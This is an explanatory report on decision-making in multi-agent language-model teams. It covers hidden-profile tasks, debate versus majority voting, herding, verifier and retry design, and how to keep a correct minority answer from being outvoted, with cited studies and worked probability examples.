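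Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985 and found that discussion often fails to bring out facts that only some members hold, because people mostly talk about what everyone already knows. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod confirmed that groups discuss far more common than unique information. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report that the meta-analysis also found groups with divided information less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all have the full facts.

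Groups of language models have the same difficulty. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people, and the right choice is North Hill. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the other two destinations look better. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two hold facts that together rule out the tunnel to East Town.

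Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent that had all the facts. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to groups of people, whose accuracy rose from 12.5 percent before discussion to 38.5 percent after it. People who had all the facts reached 60.4 percent. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 rose from 0.8 to 23.3 percent with discussion and reached 73.3 percent with all the facts. Discussion helped both people and agents, but both remained well below the accuracy they reached with all the facts.

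To find out where the agents went wrong, the researchers changed how they communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Ordinary discussion, with an extra agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
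| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they didn't volunteer or ask for them. In the two-round exchange, each agent had to contribute one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Asking agents to share everything helped less. In a separate test on three tasks, that instruction raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 46.7 percent.

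Longer discussion did not reliably help either. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 10.8 percent after five rounds, 23.3 percent after fifteen and 13.3 percent after twenty, but these differences are uncertain because there were only three tasks. Telling one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 percent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. A developer who wants a devil's advocate should test it on the model the team will use.

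HiddenBench does not show how common hidden profiles are in real work, because GPT-4.1 wrote most of its tasks and the researchers kept only those that their agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. A company can look for hidden profiles in its own system by checking whether its agents see different files, logs or search results. If they do, the simplest remedy may be to have a program share all the evidence with every agent before the vote. Discussion is more useful when there is too much evidence to share and agents have to work out which parts matter.

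### Directing the discussion

Babu and colleagues designed Consilience to control who speaks and about what. It works as follows:

1. Each agent reports how probable it thinks each option is.
2. A program combines these reports with measures of the conversation, such as whether the last message added a new fact and whether the group became confident too early.
3. A controller chooses what should happen next. It can have an agent challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, or contribute evidence that the others haven't seen.
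4. For a challenge or an explanation, the program picks the agent whose view differs most from the group's. For new evidence, it picks the agent that has spoken least.
5. The chosen agent sends one message, all agents update their reports, and the cycle repeats until the agents vote.

With 12 models on HiddenBench tasks, the best controller, which used fixed rules, averaged 83 percent accuracy, compared with 26 percent when agents simply took turns. A controller that used a language model to choose the next step reached 80 percent.

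The comparison may exaggerate the gain because the two figures seem to come from different sets of tasks. Every published score for Consilience is a multiple of 1/45, while the scores for taking turns are consistent with 65 tasks run three times each. But even if Consilience had failed all of the other 20 tasks, it would have scored 57 percent, more than twice the score for taking turns. The results also suggest that newer models still have the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 95 percent of the tasks when given all the facts but only 43 percent by taking turns.

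Consilience comes with a statistical guarantee that the controller's choices are usually close to the best available, as measured by the program's own score for how well the discussion is going. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the final answer is right. Consilience also needs many model calls, because before each message it tries out every possible step and asks all agents how that step would change their views. With four agents and four possible steps, one message takes 20 calls. In the running example, even a single step would take 31 seconds, 10 for the message and 21 for the slowest of the four reports. The two-round exchange in HiddenBench is a more practical place to start.

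### When every agent has the same evidence

Workers who all review the same change with the same files have no private facts to exchange, so discussion can help only if they correct one another's reasoning. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether agents do this. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. The study compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate in which every agent saw all the answers.

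| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy | Llama 3.1-8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate usually did better than one agent, but a vote without debate did better still. For Qwen, the whole difference between that vote and the two-round debate comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right on 99 percent of the questions and the debating team on 76 percent. Over the other six benchmarks, the two methods scored 73.2 and 73.4 percent. For Llama, the vote without debate was ahead by 2.5 points even when arithmetic was excluded. These results are therefore stronger evidence that debate adds little to a vote than that it does harm.

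Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. Each agent has a weight α for every possible answer, and it gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. When it reads the team's answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. If c₁ agents gave the right answer and N answered in all, the agent's new probability of being right is

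$$p' = \frac{\alpha_1 + c_1}{\sum_k \alpha_k + N}$$

Suppose five workers each start with a weight of 4 on the right verdict and 1 on the wrong one, so each is right 80 percent of the time. They then hear all five verdicts and add 1 to the matching weight for each. If all five verdicts are right, each worker's probability of being right rises to (4 + 5)/(5 + 5) = 90 percent. If three are right, it falls to 70 percent. On average four are right, which leaves it at 80 percent. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, as it does for identical copies that all hear each other.

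In this model, debate doesn't change the average worker's accuracy, but it makes the team's vote less accurate. After a round, all five workers have learned from the same five answers, so an unlucky set misleads them all at once. The majority vote in the example is right 94.2 percent of the time before the debate, 92.0 percent after one round and 91.2 percent after two.

However, the model's agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them, so a correct proof has no more influence than a confident guess. Critics of debate need to show that real agents behave this way. The experiment is better evidence, because the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round. Other agents may respond more to good reasons. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 groups and found that discussion improved accuracy on mathematics questions because agents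 with the correct answer had the most influence. But an improvement over the agents' first answers may not be an improvement over a vote on those answers.

Choi and colleagues also tried to bias the debate towards correct answers. When they fixed each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, Qwen's accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9 percent. A real team couldn't do this because it would need to know the right answer. The figure also overstates what better debate could achieve, because even an agent that guessed at random would eventually find the right answer and keep it. A usable version, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, reached 76.3 percent after two rounds, slightly below the plain vote.

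Giving the agents different roles made debate more useful on one of two benchmarks. On medical questions, a team that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored 84.2 percent after two rounds of debate and 82.4 percent with a plain vote. On school mathematics, debate lowered a similarly mixed team's score by 13 points.

### Agents that give up correct answers

Several experiments have found that agents change their minds easily. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Aiello (2026) paired seven open-weight models on language tasks and found that an agent often dropped its first judgement after one exchange with a peer that disagreed. Models that always gave the same answer when alone could be among the easiest to persuade, and small models persuaded others as well as large ones did. A company therefore can't assume that the strongest model in a mixed team will persuade the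 others. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna report that debate among copies of one model often did worse on hard benchmarks than a single copy working alone.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), involved 168,480 agents built on 13 models. Each agent chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose alone, while others saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. The researchers ran eight separate populations of each model under each form of influence to see whether the same songs would win every time.

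For nearly every model, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who chose alone did. When agents saw only popularity counts, their recommendations departed from independent judgement about nine times as far as people's had in an earlier experiment of the same design. When the list was also sorted by popularity, they departed four times as far as people's. Reasoning models were less easily influenced, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

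Choosing a song had no right answer, so Hashemi and colleagues measured influence rather than error. Their agents also knew little about the songs on the list, which makes following the crowd more reasonable. Agents with their own evidence may be better at resisting the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on herding among investors and found that AI agents relied mainly on their private information, more so than people did. In software work, agents can often check what a colleague tells them. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes teams of coding agents that usually inspected the relevant source or test before accepting a peer's diagnosis.

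Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement among workers who never conferred, even when the discussion does not lower accuracy. If one worker's early message persuaded four others, their five matching votes may carry little more information than one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that estimates how each agent would have voted without seeing the others' messages, and gives less weight to votes that the messages changed. A company can get much of the same information by recording every worker's verdict before the discussion starts. It should not apply the formulas for independent votes to verdicts given after the discussion.

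### Voting, consensus and independent drafts

A team that discusses also needs a way to settle on an answer. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared two. In their consensus method, three agents took turns improving an answer until enough of them agreed. In their voting method, the agents discussed for three rounds and then voted on their separate answers. With Llama 3 8B, voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher on reasoning tasks, and consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks. Results differed widely between benchmarks, and some of these differences vanished with the larger Llama 3 70B.

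| Benchmark | Voting minus consensus, 8B model | Voting minus consensus, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | +13.1 | +13.5 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | +26.4 | −1.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | −4.9 | −2.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | −1.3 | −0.6 |

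Two thirds of voting's 13.2-point advantage in reasoning tasks comes from the murder mysteries, where the small model often failed to follow the consensus instructions. With the larger model, voting leads by an average of 4.4 points in reasoning tasks, nearly all from reading comprehension, and consensus leads by an average of 0.7 points in knowledge tasks. The larger model's discussions also rarely beat a single agent that reasoned step by step. These results are too weak to support a general rule that reasoning tasks need a vote and knowledge tasks need consensus.

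The study's more useful advice is to have agents write their drafts independently. When agents spoke in turn, the later ones tended to polish the first agent's answer instead of proposing their own. Having every agent write a draft before seeing anyone else's raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3 points on average. A stricter version, in which agents never exchanged messages and saw only one another's latest solutions, raised it by 7.4 points. Independent drafts need not take longer than speaking in turn, because all agents can write at once.

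Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the number of discussion rounds before the vote from one to ten. Accuracy on StrategyQA tended to fall slightly as rounds were added, apart from an unexplained jump at the tenth, whereas adding agents tended to raise it. This and the decline after the second round in Choi's experiments suggest that a team that discusses should usually stop after one or two rounds.

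Human teams can end a discussion without full agreement. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), Kathleen Eisenhardt studied eight microcomputer firms. In the firms that decided quickly, executives discussed an issue and tried to agree. If they couldn't, the chief executive and the manager responsible for that area decided, taking the others' views into account. Slower teams tended to keep looking for agreement or wait until a deadline forced a decision. A study of eight firms in one industry can't establish that this habit made the firms faster, but a team of agents can easily follow a similar rule by holding one round of discussion, then applying its acceptance threshold to whatever verdicts the workers have.

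### When a round is worth its delay

If workers hold different evidence, they should exchange it before every vote, even when their first verdicts agree. In a hidden profile, the workers typically agree on the wrong answer, so agreement doesn't mean they can skip the exchange. They should share facts before verdicts, so that there is no majority to follow yet.

If all workers have the same evidence, the company can hold a discussion round only when the vote is close. In the running example, the first four replies split two to two in 15.4 percent of cases. The fifth worker then decides alone and is wrong one time in five. These cases account for 3.1 of the vote's 5.8 percentage points of error, so discussion can correct the most errors there. If the team waits for the fifth reply and then holds a round only in these cases, the average time rises from 11.8 seconds to 13.6, compared with 34.6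 if it holds a round every time. Discussion reduces errors only if the team is then right in more than 80 percent of these cases. Close votes are likely to involve harder changes, so a company should measure the team's accuracy after discussing them instead of assuming it.

The money for a discussion might also be better spent on more workers. If errors are independent, expanding the team from five workers to nine removes about two thirds of the remaining errors without any discussion. If workers share many of their errors, extra votes help little, so discussion compares more favorably. But it still needs at least one worker to raise the right objection, which may not happen when copies share a mistake.

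Discussion is most promising when workers can check one another's claims, for example by running a test that one of them says will fail. A worker that has seen the test fail has a better reason to change its verdict than one that has only been outvoted. To find out whether its workers change their verdicts for good reasons, a company can run a round of discussion on past changes and count how many verdicts go from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. It should also compare the final vote with a vote on the first verdicts, because discussion can raise the workers' average accuracy and still make the team's decision worse.

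## Placing checks after the vote

A worker that runs a test to settle a disagreement is acting as a verifier. A company can also add a separate check after the vote, in which a verifier approves the team's answer, sends it back for another attempt or refers it to a person.

### Programs, agents and people as verifiers

| Verifier | Usual time | Why it accepts bad work | Why it rejects good work |
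|---|---|---|---|
| Program (tests, proof checker) | seconds to minutes | nobody specified the property that fails | the test is wrong or out of date |
| Agent | seconds to about 20 minutes | it checks superficially or makes the workers' mistake | it reports a fault that isn't there |
| Person | hours to days, including the queue | too little time for each change | misunderstanding |

Programs are fast and consistent, but they check only what they were written to check. *MAESTRO* (2026), which describes a set of tests for multi-agent systems, reports that 75 percent of failures were silent, meaning that the system returned a plausible but unusable answer with no error message. A program that checks only for crashes would accept these answers.

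Agents can judge things that no test covers, such as whether a change does what its author intended, but they often don't look closely enough. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. System design accounted for 44.2 percent of all failures, poor coordination between agents for 32.3 percent and problems with verification for 23.5 percent. The verification problems were stopping too early (6.2 percent of all failures), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2 percent), and checking but reaching the wrong conclusion (9.1 percent).

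Adding a check against the task's overall goal raised one system's success rate by 15.6 percentage points. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current verifiers may be more thorough. But the 23.5 percent probably understates what better checking could achieve, because a good verifier can also catch mistakes caused by the design or by misunderstandings between agents.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human peer reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, with 45 scientists assessing the reviews. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct and the rest were false alarms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two humans and 5.1 percent for a human and an AI. A company that already has one AI verifier may therefore learn more from adding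 a person than from adding a second AI.

AI reviewers also miss things. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tried AI reviews for its 2026 meeting and then surveyed participants, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Of the respondents, 49.4 percent agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0 percent disagreed. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure how often the AI reviews missed something.

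People can find errors that nobody thought to test for, but it can take them a long time. After Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians checked it for two months before one of them asked the question that exposed a critical gap, according to Anthropic.

### Generating, checking and retrying

Suppose a worker in the running example gives a verdict with its reasons, and a verifier either accepts it or has a new worker start from scratch. This continues until the verifier accepts a verdict. Let p be the chance that a worker is right, let a be the chance that the verifier rejects a right verdict, and let b be the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

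An attempt ends in a right, accepted verdict with probability p(1 − a), and in a wrong, accepted one with probability (1 − p)b. Any other attempt leads to a retry, which has the same chances as the one before. The share of final verdicts that are right, and the average number of attempts, are therefore

$$P = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)\,b} \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[N] = \frac{1}{p(1-a)+(1-p)\,b}$$

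Suppose the vote is right 80 percent of the time, and the verifier wrongly rejects 10 percent of right verdicts and wrongly accepts 20 percent of wrong ones. The verifier then accepts a right verdict in 72 percent of attempts and a wrong one in 4 percent. If the team retries until a verdict is accepted, the final verdict is right 0.72/0.76 = 94.7 percent of the time, after an average of 1/0.76 = 1.32 attempts.

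This is slightly more accurate than a majority vote among five workers. If the verifier is an agent that also takes 10 seconds, this arrangement uses 2.6 replies, compared with 3.6 for a vote that stops once three workers agree. But it takes 26 seconds instead of 11.8, because each step has to wait for the one before it.

When only two verdicts are possible, a team could reverse a rejected verdict instead of retrying, which might be quicker. This would give 88 percent accuracy overall. The verifier rejects 8 right verdicts for every 16 wrong ones, so a third of the reversals would make a right verdict wrong.

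The check multiplies the odds that a verdict is right by (1 − a)/b, where a is the false rejection rate and b is the false acceptance rate. Here that factor is 4.5. False acceptances therefore affect accuracy much more than false rejections, which mostly add delay. Halving false acceptances to 10 percent raises accuracy to 97.3 percent, while halving false rejections to 5 percent raises it only to 95.0 percent.

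| Verifier | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | Final answers right | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another worker | 20% | 20% | 94.1% | 1.47 |
| The verifier above | 10% | 20% | 94.7% | 1.32 |
| A stricter verifier | 20% | 10% | 97.0% | 1.52 |
| A worker whose errors correlate at 0.5 with the first worker's | 10% | 60% | 85.7% | 1.19 |
| An exact checker | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.25 |

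Using another worker as the verifier gives exactly the same result as voting until one verdict leads by two, because both processes end when a pair of workers agrees and start again when the pair disagrees. A separate verifier is therefore worth having only if it is more accurate than a worker, cheaper to run, or wrong on different cases.

The same formula applies to a check after a vote, with p as the accuracy of the vote. If the team votes again whenever the verifier rejects the result, the accuracy of a five-worker majority rises from 94.2 to 98.7 percent, and the team needs 1.16 votes on average.

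### When retries are not independent

The formula assumes that each attempt is equally likely to be right, regardless of earlier attempts, and that the verifier's errors are also independent. Retrying the same change with the same model often breaks both assumptions.

The model from an earlier example is always right on three quarters of changes but only 20 percent of the time on the rest. It is still right 80 percent of the time overall, but the final accuracy is 88.2 percent instead of 94.7 because barely half of the verdicts that the verifier accepts on the hard changes are right. The final accuracy is still higher than the 75 percent that a large vote among copies of that model achieves.

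A verifier that keeps rejecting the right answer does even more damage. Suppose its 10 percent of false rejections all fall on the same tenth of changes, so that it rejects every right verdict on those changes. If retries are unlimited, the loop on those changes ends only when the verifier accepts a wrong verdict, which takes 25 attempts on average. Overall accuracy falls to 85.7 percent.

A limit on retries prevents most of this. If the company refers a change to a person after three rejected attempts, it refers about 9 percent of changes, and the verdicts that the verifier accepts are right 94 percent of the time. An unusually long run of rejections may mean that something is wrong with the verifier, the instructions or the task.

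### An exact checker in place of a vote

If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, the team needs only one right answer, however many wrong ones it produces. In a team of five workers who each succeed 5 percent of the time, a majority would be right in only about 0.1 percent of cases. With an exact verifier, the same workers would always find a right answer eventually, after 20 attempts on average.

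The computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on such checks. Martin and colleagues describe a run in which 1,000 agents each checked their own proofs in Lean and submitted them to a shared repository, where a grader checked them again. The run used a third as many output tokens as Anthropic's first proof, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days in August 2026. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size, because the 1,000 agents used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the first run.

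The agents in the August run still checked each other's work, but before Lean's exact check instead of after it. Lean can confirm a proof, but an agent's failure to find one doesn't show whether the statement is false or just hard to prove. Other agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

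These reviews sometimes failed. On the last day, an agent reported that a lemma it had approved was false as written, after another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. Fallible verifiers are much safer when followed by an exact checker than as the last check. Here, a mistaken approval could waste the team's time but could not put a false theorem into the finished proof, because Lean would have rejected any attempted proof of it.

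Even an exact checker can leave gaps. During the run, the platform checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it depended on were true. If two theorems had depended on each other, both might have passed. Anthropic therefore planned a recheck that would recompile the whole proof and confirm that it contained no circular arguments and relied on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The recheck covered all 29,511 theorems in the final proof.

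A proof checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) cites an audit in which only about 43 percent of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. The statement of Fermat's theorem is short enough for a person to check, and Anthropic also used a program to confirm that it matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

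For larger projects, Prove2Me (the platform used in the August run) limits human review to the main theorem, its definitions and a few milestone lemmas. An agent that has not seen the original translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original. Agents can add other lemmas without human review, because those matter only if they help prove the statements people have checked.

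The company in the running example has no exact checker, because nobody can write down everything that makes a code change good. But it can test for some of those things, and tests that are fast and use little compute should run before the vote. Suppose tests catch half of the bad changes and never reject a good one. If a false acceptance does 20 times as much harm as a false rejection, the loss per 1,000 changes with a 3 of 5 vote falls from 168 units to 110, and workers have 50 fewer changes to review. The real reduction in loss may be smaller, because the bad changes that pass the tests are probably also harder for workers to spot.

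### Which votes to check first

If a verifier is too slow or expensive to check every verdict, the company has to choose which ones to check. Checking close votes makes sense when workers err independently, because a narrow majority is then more likely to be wrong than a wide one. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) shows that shared errors can reverse this.

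The study is a mathematical model of nine workers voting on a yes-or-no question. In 90 percent of cases, each worker errs independently 20 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent, something misleads the whole team, such as a faulty document they have all read. Each worker is then wrong 80 percent of the time in one version of the model and 90 percent in another. The verifier's verdict replaces the majority's and is wrong 2 percent of the time in both kinds of case.

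Krishnamaneni and Kurni compared three ways of choosing which verdicts to check, using the same number of checks for each. One checks votes of 5–4 and 6–3, which make up about a quarter of cases. Another picks cases at random, and the third ranks votes by how much a check reduces the expected error.

| Workers wrong in a shared failure | Error with no checks | Checking close votes | Checking at random | Checking by expected benefit |
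|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% of the time | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

Checking close votes beats random checking in the moderate version but loses to it in the severe one. The reason becomes clear from how often each kind of majority is wrong, which follows from the model's formulas:

| Vote | Majority wrong, moderate failures | Majority wrong, severe failures |
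|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In the moderate version, workers are wrong during a failure exactly as often as they are right in normal cases. A misled team is therefore unanimous as often as a normal one, 13 percent of the time, so unanimity doesn't help detect a failure. In the severe version, a misled team is unanimously wrong 39 percent of the time. Failures are then more common among unanimous votes than among split ones, and almost a quarter of unanimous votes are wrong.

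The best rule for the severe version is to check all unanimous votes first, then the 5–4 votes, and use any remaining checks on 8–1 votes. Checking close votes does badly because more than two thirds of the checks go to 6–3 votes, which are the least likely to be wrong.

The verifier should, if possible, get its evidence from a different source than the workers, because a verifier that reads the same misleading document can correct their ordinary slips but not the mistake they all share. In the moderate version, if the verifier is always wrong during a shared failure, checking every case raises the error slightly, from 11.57 to 11.80 percent, while checking only the 5–4 votes lowers it to 10.39 percent.

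These results come from calculating every possible combination of nine votes, not from an experiment with language models. They show that checking close votes first can be a mistake, but not how often this is true for real teams. The calculation also assumes that every check takes the same resources and every shared failure is equally severe. Copies of one language model that almost always agree will produce few close votes, so a company that checks only close votes would miss most of its wrong verdicts.

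Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest measuring the error rates of the majority and the verifier at each margin on cases with known answers. A company could do this by checking a small random sample of every kind of vote, including unanimous ones, and then moving most of its checks to where they correct the most errors. It would have to let the sampled votes run to the end, because stopping early would leave the final margin unknown.

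The same model also applies to teams with several levels. Suppose nine workers report to three branch leads, who report to a coordinator. If each lead passes on only its branch's majority verdict, the final decision can differ from the majority vote of all nine workers. For example, if two branches approve a change by two votes to one and the third rejects it unanimously, the coordinator sees two approvals out of three, although only four of the nine workers approved.

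This happens for 54 of the 512 possible combinations of votes. When workers err independently, it raises the error rate from 1.96 to 3.02 percent. If the leads pass on vote counts instead, the coordinator can compute the exact result from three messages instead of nine. It also gets the margin, which it needs to choose what to check, and can apply any acceptance threshold.

### When checking limits throughput

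A team can't release answers faster than its verifiers can check them. A verifier that checks c answers per minute and accepts a share A of them releases at most c × A answers per minute. For example, a verifier that takes 10 seconds per check and accepts 76 percent of answers can release at most 4.56 answers per minute, no matter how many workers the team adds.

That is just enough for the 4.5 changes a minute in the earlier queueing example, but the verifier is busy 98.7 percent of the time, so a long queue builds up. By the formula from that example, a check takes nearly 13 minutes on average, including the wait. Adding a second verifier and splitting the work evenly cuts this to 20 seconds.

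Exact checkers can become bottlenecks too. In many Lean projects, changing one file means rechecking everything that depends on it, so new work waits in a single queue. The Prove2Me study by Chen and colleagues reports that this queue was the bottleneck for earlier large teams of agents. Prove2Me avoids much of the rechecking by storing statements and proofs separately, so a new proof of a theorem doesn't affect the work that builds on it.

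The pressure is greatest when people do the checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked developers to double their output with AI. It covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026. From early 2025 to the end of the study, the number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

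The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews also became less detailed. The share of changes with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, while about half of all changes continued to receive human approval without a comment.

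Changes that still got a substantive human review took longer. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging, including time spent writing the code. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered in 2026 because more changes bypassed human review, not because people reviewed faster.

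The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers who submitted AI-written changes were not disproportionately likely to submit bug fixes soon afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss defects nobody had noticed yet. The company also gave developers unlimited access to AI tools and had many new projects, so other firms may see smaller increases in output and less pressure on reviewers.

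In the running example, if a person needs 10 minutes to review a change, reviewing all 270 changes an hour would take 45 people working nonstop. The company could instead have an agent check only the changes that a 3 of 5 vote approves. If that agent is the verifier from the retry example and its objections are final, the loss per 1,000 changes falls only from 168 units to 160, because the verifier stops most of the bad changes that passed the vote but also rejects about 85 good ones.

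If a person decides whenever the verifier objects, and is always right, the loss falls to 75 units. People then review about 89 of every 1,000 changes, or 24 an hour, which five reviewers could handle. These figures assume that the verifier's errors are independent of the workers'. If the verifier shares enough of their errors to accept 60 percent of the bad changes that pass the vote, instead of 20 percent, the loss is 122 units. People who review only the verifier's objections would never see the bad changes it accepts, so the company should also have them review a random sample of the changes that both the vote and the verifier accepted.

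## Keeping a correct minority answer from being lost

When a majority outvotes a worker who is right, the team has the correct answer but fails to recognise it. Recognising it is hard because most dissenters are wrong, so a rule meant to rescue correct answers can easily discard more of them than it saves.

### Two override rates

The override rate is the frequency of minority overrides, expressed as a share of either all cases or split votes. The first figure is the accuracy the team could gain by recognising every correct dissenter, and the second is how often a dissenter is right. For three workers in the running example, the override rate is 9.6 percent of all cases and 20 percent of split votes.

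The 20 percent follows from the workers' accuracy p. On a yes-or-no question, one right worker faces two wrong ones with probability 3p(1 − p)², and one wrong worker faces two right ones with probability 3p²(1 − p). If errors are independent, the dissenter in a split is therefore right with probability

$$\frac{3p(1-p)^2}{3p(1-p)^2+3p^2(1-p)} = 1-p$$

The 20 percent is an average over lone approvals and lone rejections, which differ widely in accuracy. If 90 percent of changes are good, a worker who alone rejects a change is right only 2.7 percent of the time, but a worker who alone approves one is right 69 percent of the time. A company should therefore count the two kinds of dissent separately.

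### How often the minority is right

*Minority Sentinel* measured both rates with three agents built on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, discussed them for two rounds and then voted. The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those, or 25.5 percent of splits and 10.0 percent of all questions. The majority was right on 74.3 percent of questions, so choosing perfectly between the two sides would have raised accuracy to 84.3 percent.

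The study attributes the lost answers to shared errors, but the 25.5 percent figure does not establish this. On yes-or-no questions, three independent agents would produce the same figure if each were right 74.5 percent of the time. But five of the six benchmarks have more than two possible answers. On those, independent errors should lead to fewer lost answers, because two wrong agents will often choose different wrong answers. With four options and evenly spread errors, agents with the same accuracy would produce splits in which the dissenter is right only 10 percent of the time. A rate of 25.5 percent on such questions suggests that wrong agents tend to choose the same option, unless the agents are much less accurate than assumed.

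WinoGrande allows a cleaner test because its questions have only two options. Its published counts imply that an average agent was right 73.8 percent of the time. If errors were independent, the dissenter would be right in 26 percent of splits, but it was right in 14 percent. Yet all three agents were wrong on 9 percent of the questions, about five times as many as independence predicts. The agents clearly shared errors, which the override rate did not show.

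Shared errors can also raise the rate at which the dissenter is right. For three workers who are each right 80 percent of the time and have the latent correlation of 0.58 used earlier, the dissenter is right in 35 percent of splits, compared with 20 percent if their errors were independent. The share of questions that nobody gets right is a better sign of shared error. In *Minority Sentinel*, neither side had the right answer on 15.7 percent of questions, so no method of choosing between them could have helped on those questions.

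The agents voted after a discussion, so the counts also miss dissenters who were right but gave in before the vote. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked agents from their first answers to the team's final one in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. A correct minority changed the result in 5.8 percent of cases and failed to change it in 13.5 percent. Discussion therefore saved about three in ten correct minority answers overall, but only about one in sixteen on ethics questions.

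Teams of seven agents also lost more correct minority answers than teams of three. If errors were independent and each worker were right 80 percent of the time, the larger teams would lose fewer. A wrong majority would override a correct minority in 3.3 percent of all cases with seven workers, compared with 9.6 percent with three. When workers share errors, a larger team is more likely to include someone who is right, but its majority is wrong almost as often as a smaller team's. At a latent correlation of 0.58, the override rate rises from 10.8 percent of cases with three workers to 12.4 percent with five.

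The rates in *Minority Sentinel* may not be typical of other teams. Its agents split on 76 of 137 grade-school mathematics problems, while the two models in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) disagreed on only 3 percent of problems from the same benchmark. The selection of questions or the way the study matched answers might explain the gap.

### When overturning a majority pays

If losing a correct minority answer is as harmful as overturning a correct majority, a team should overturn the majority only when the dissenter is more likely to be right. On a yes-or-no question, the dissenter's probability of being right must be above 50 percent. It can be lower on a question with many possible answers, because both sides may be wrong and replacing one wrong answer with another does no harm.

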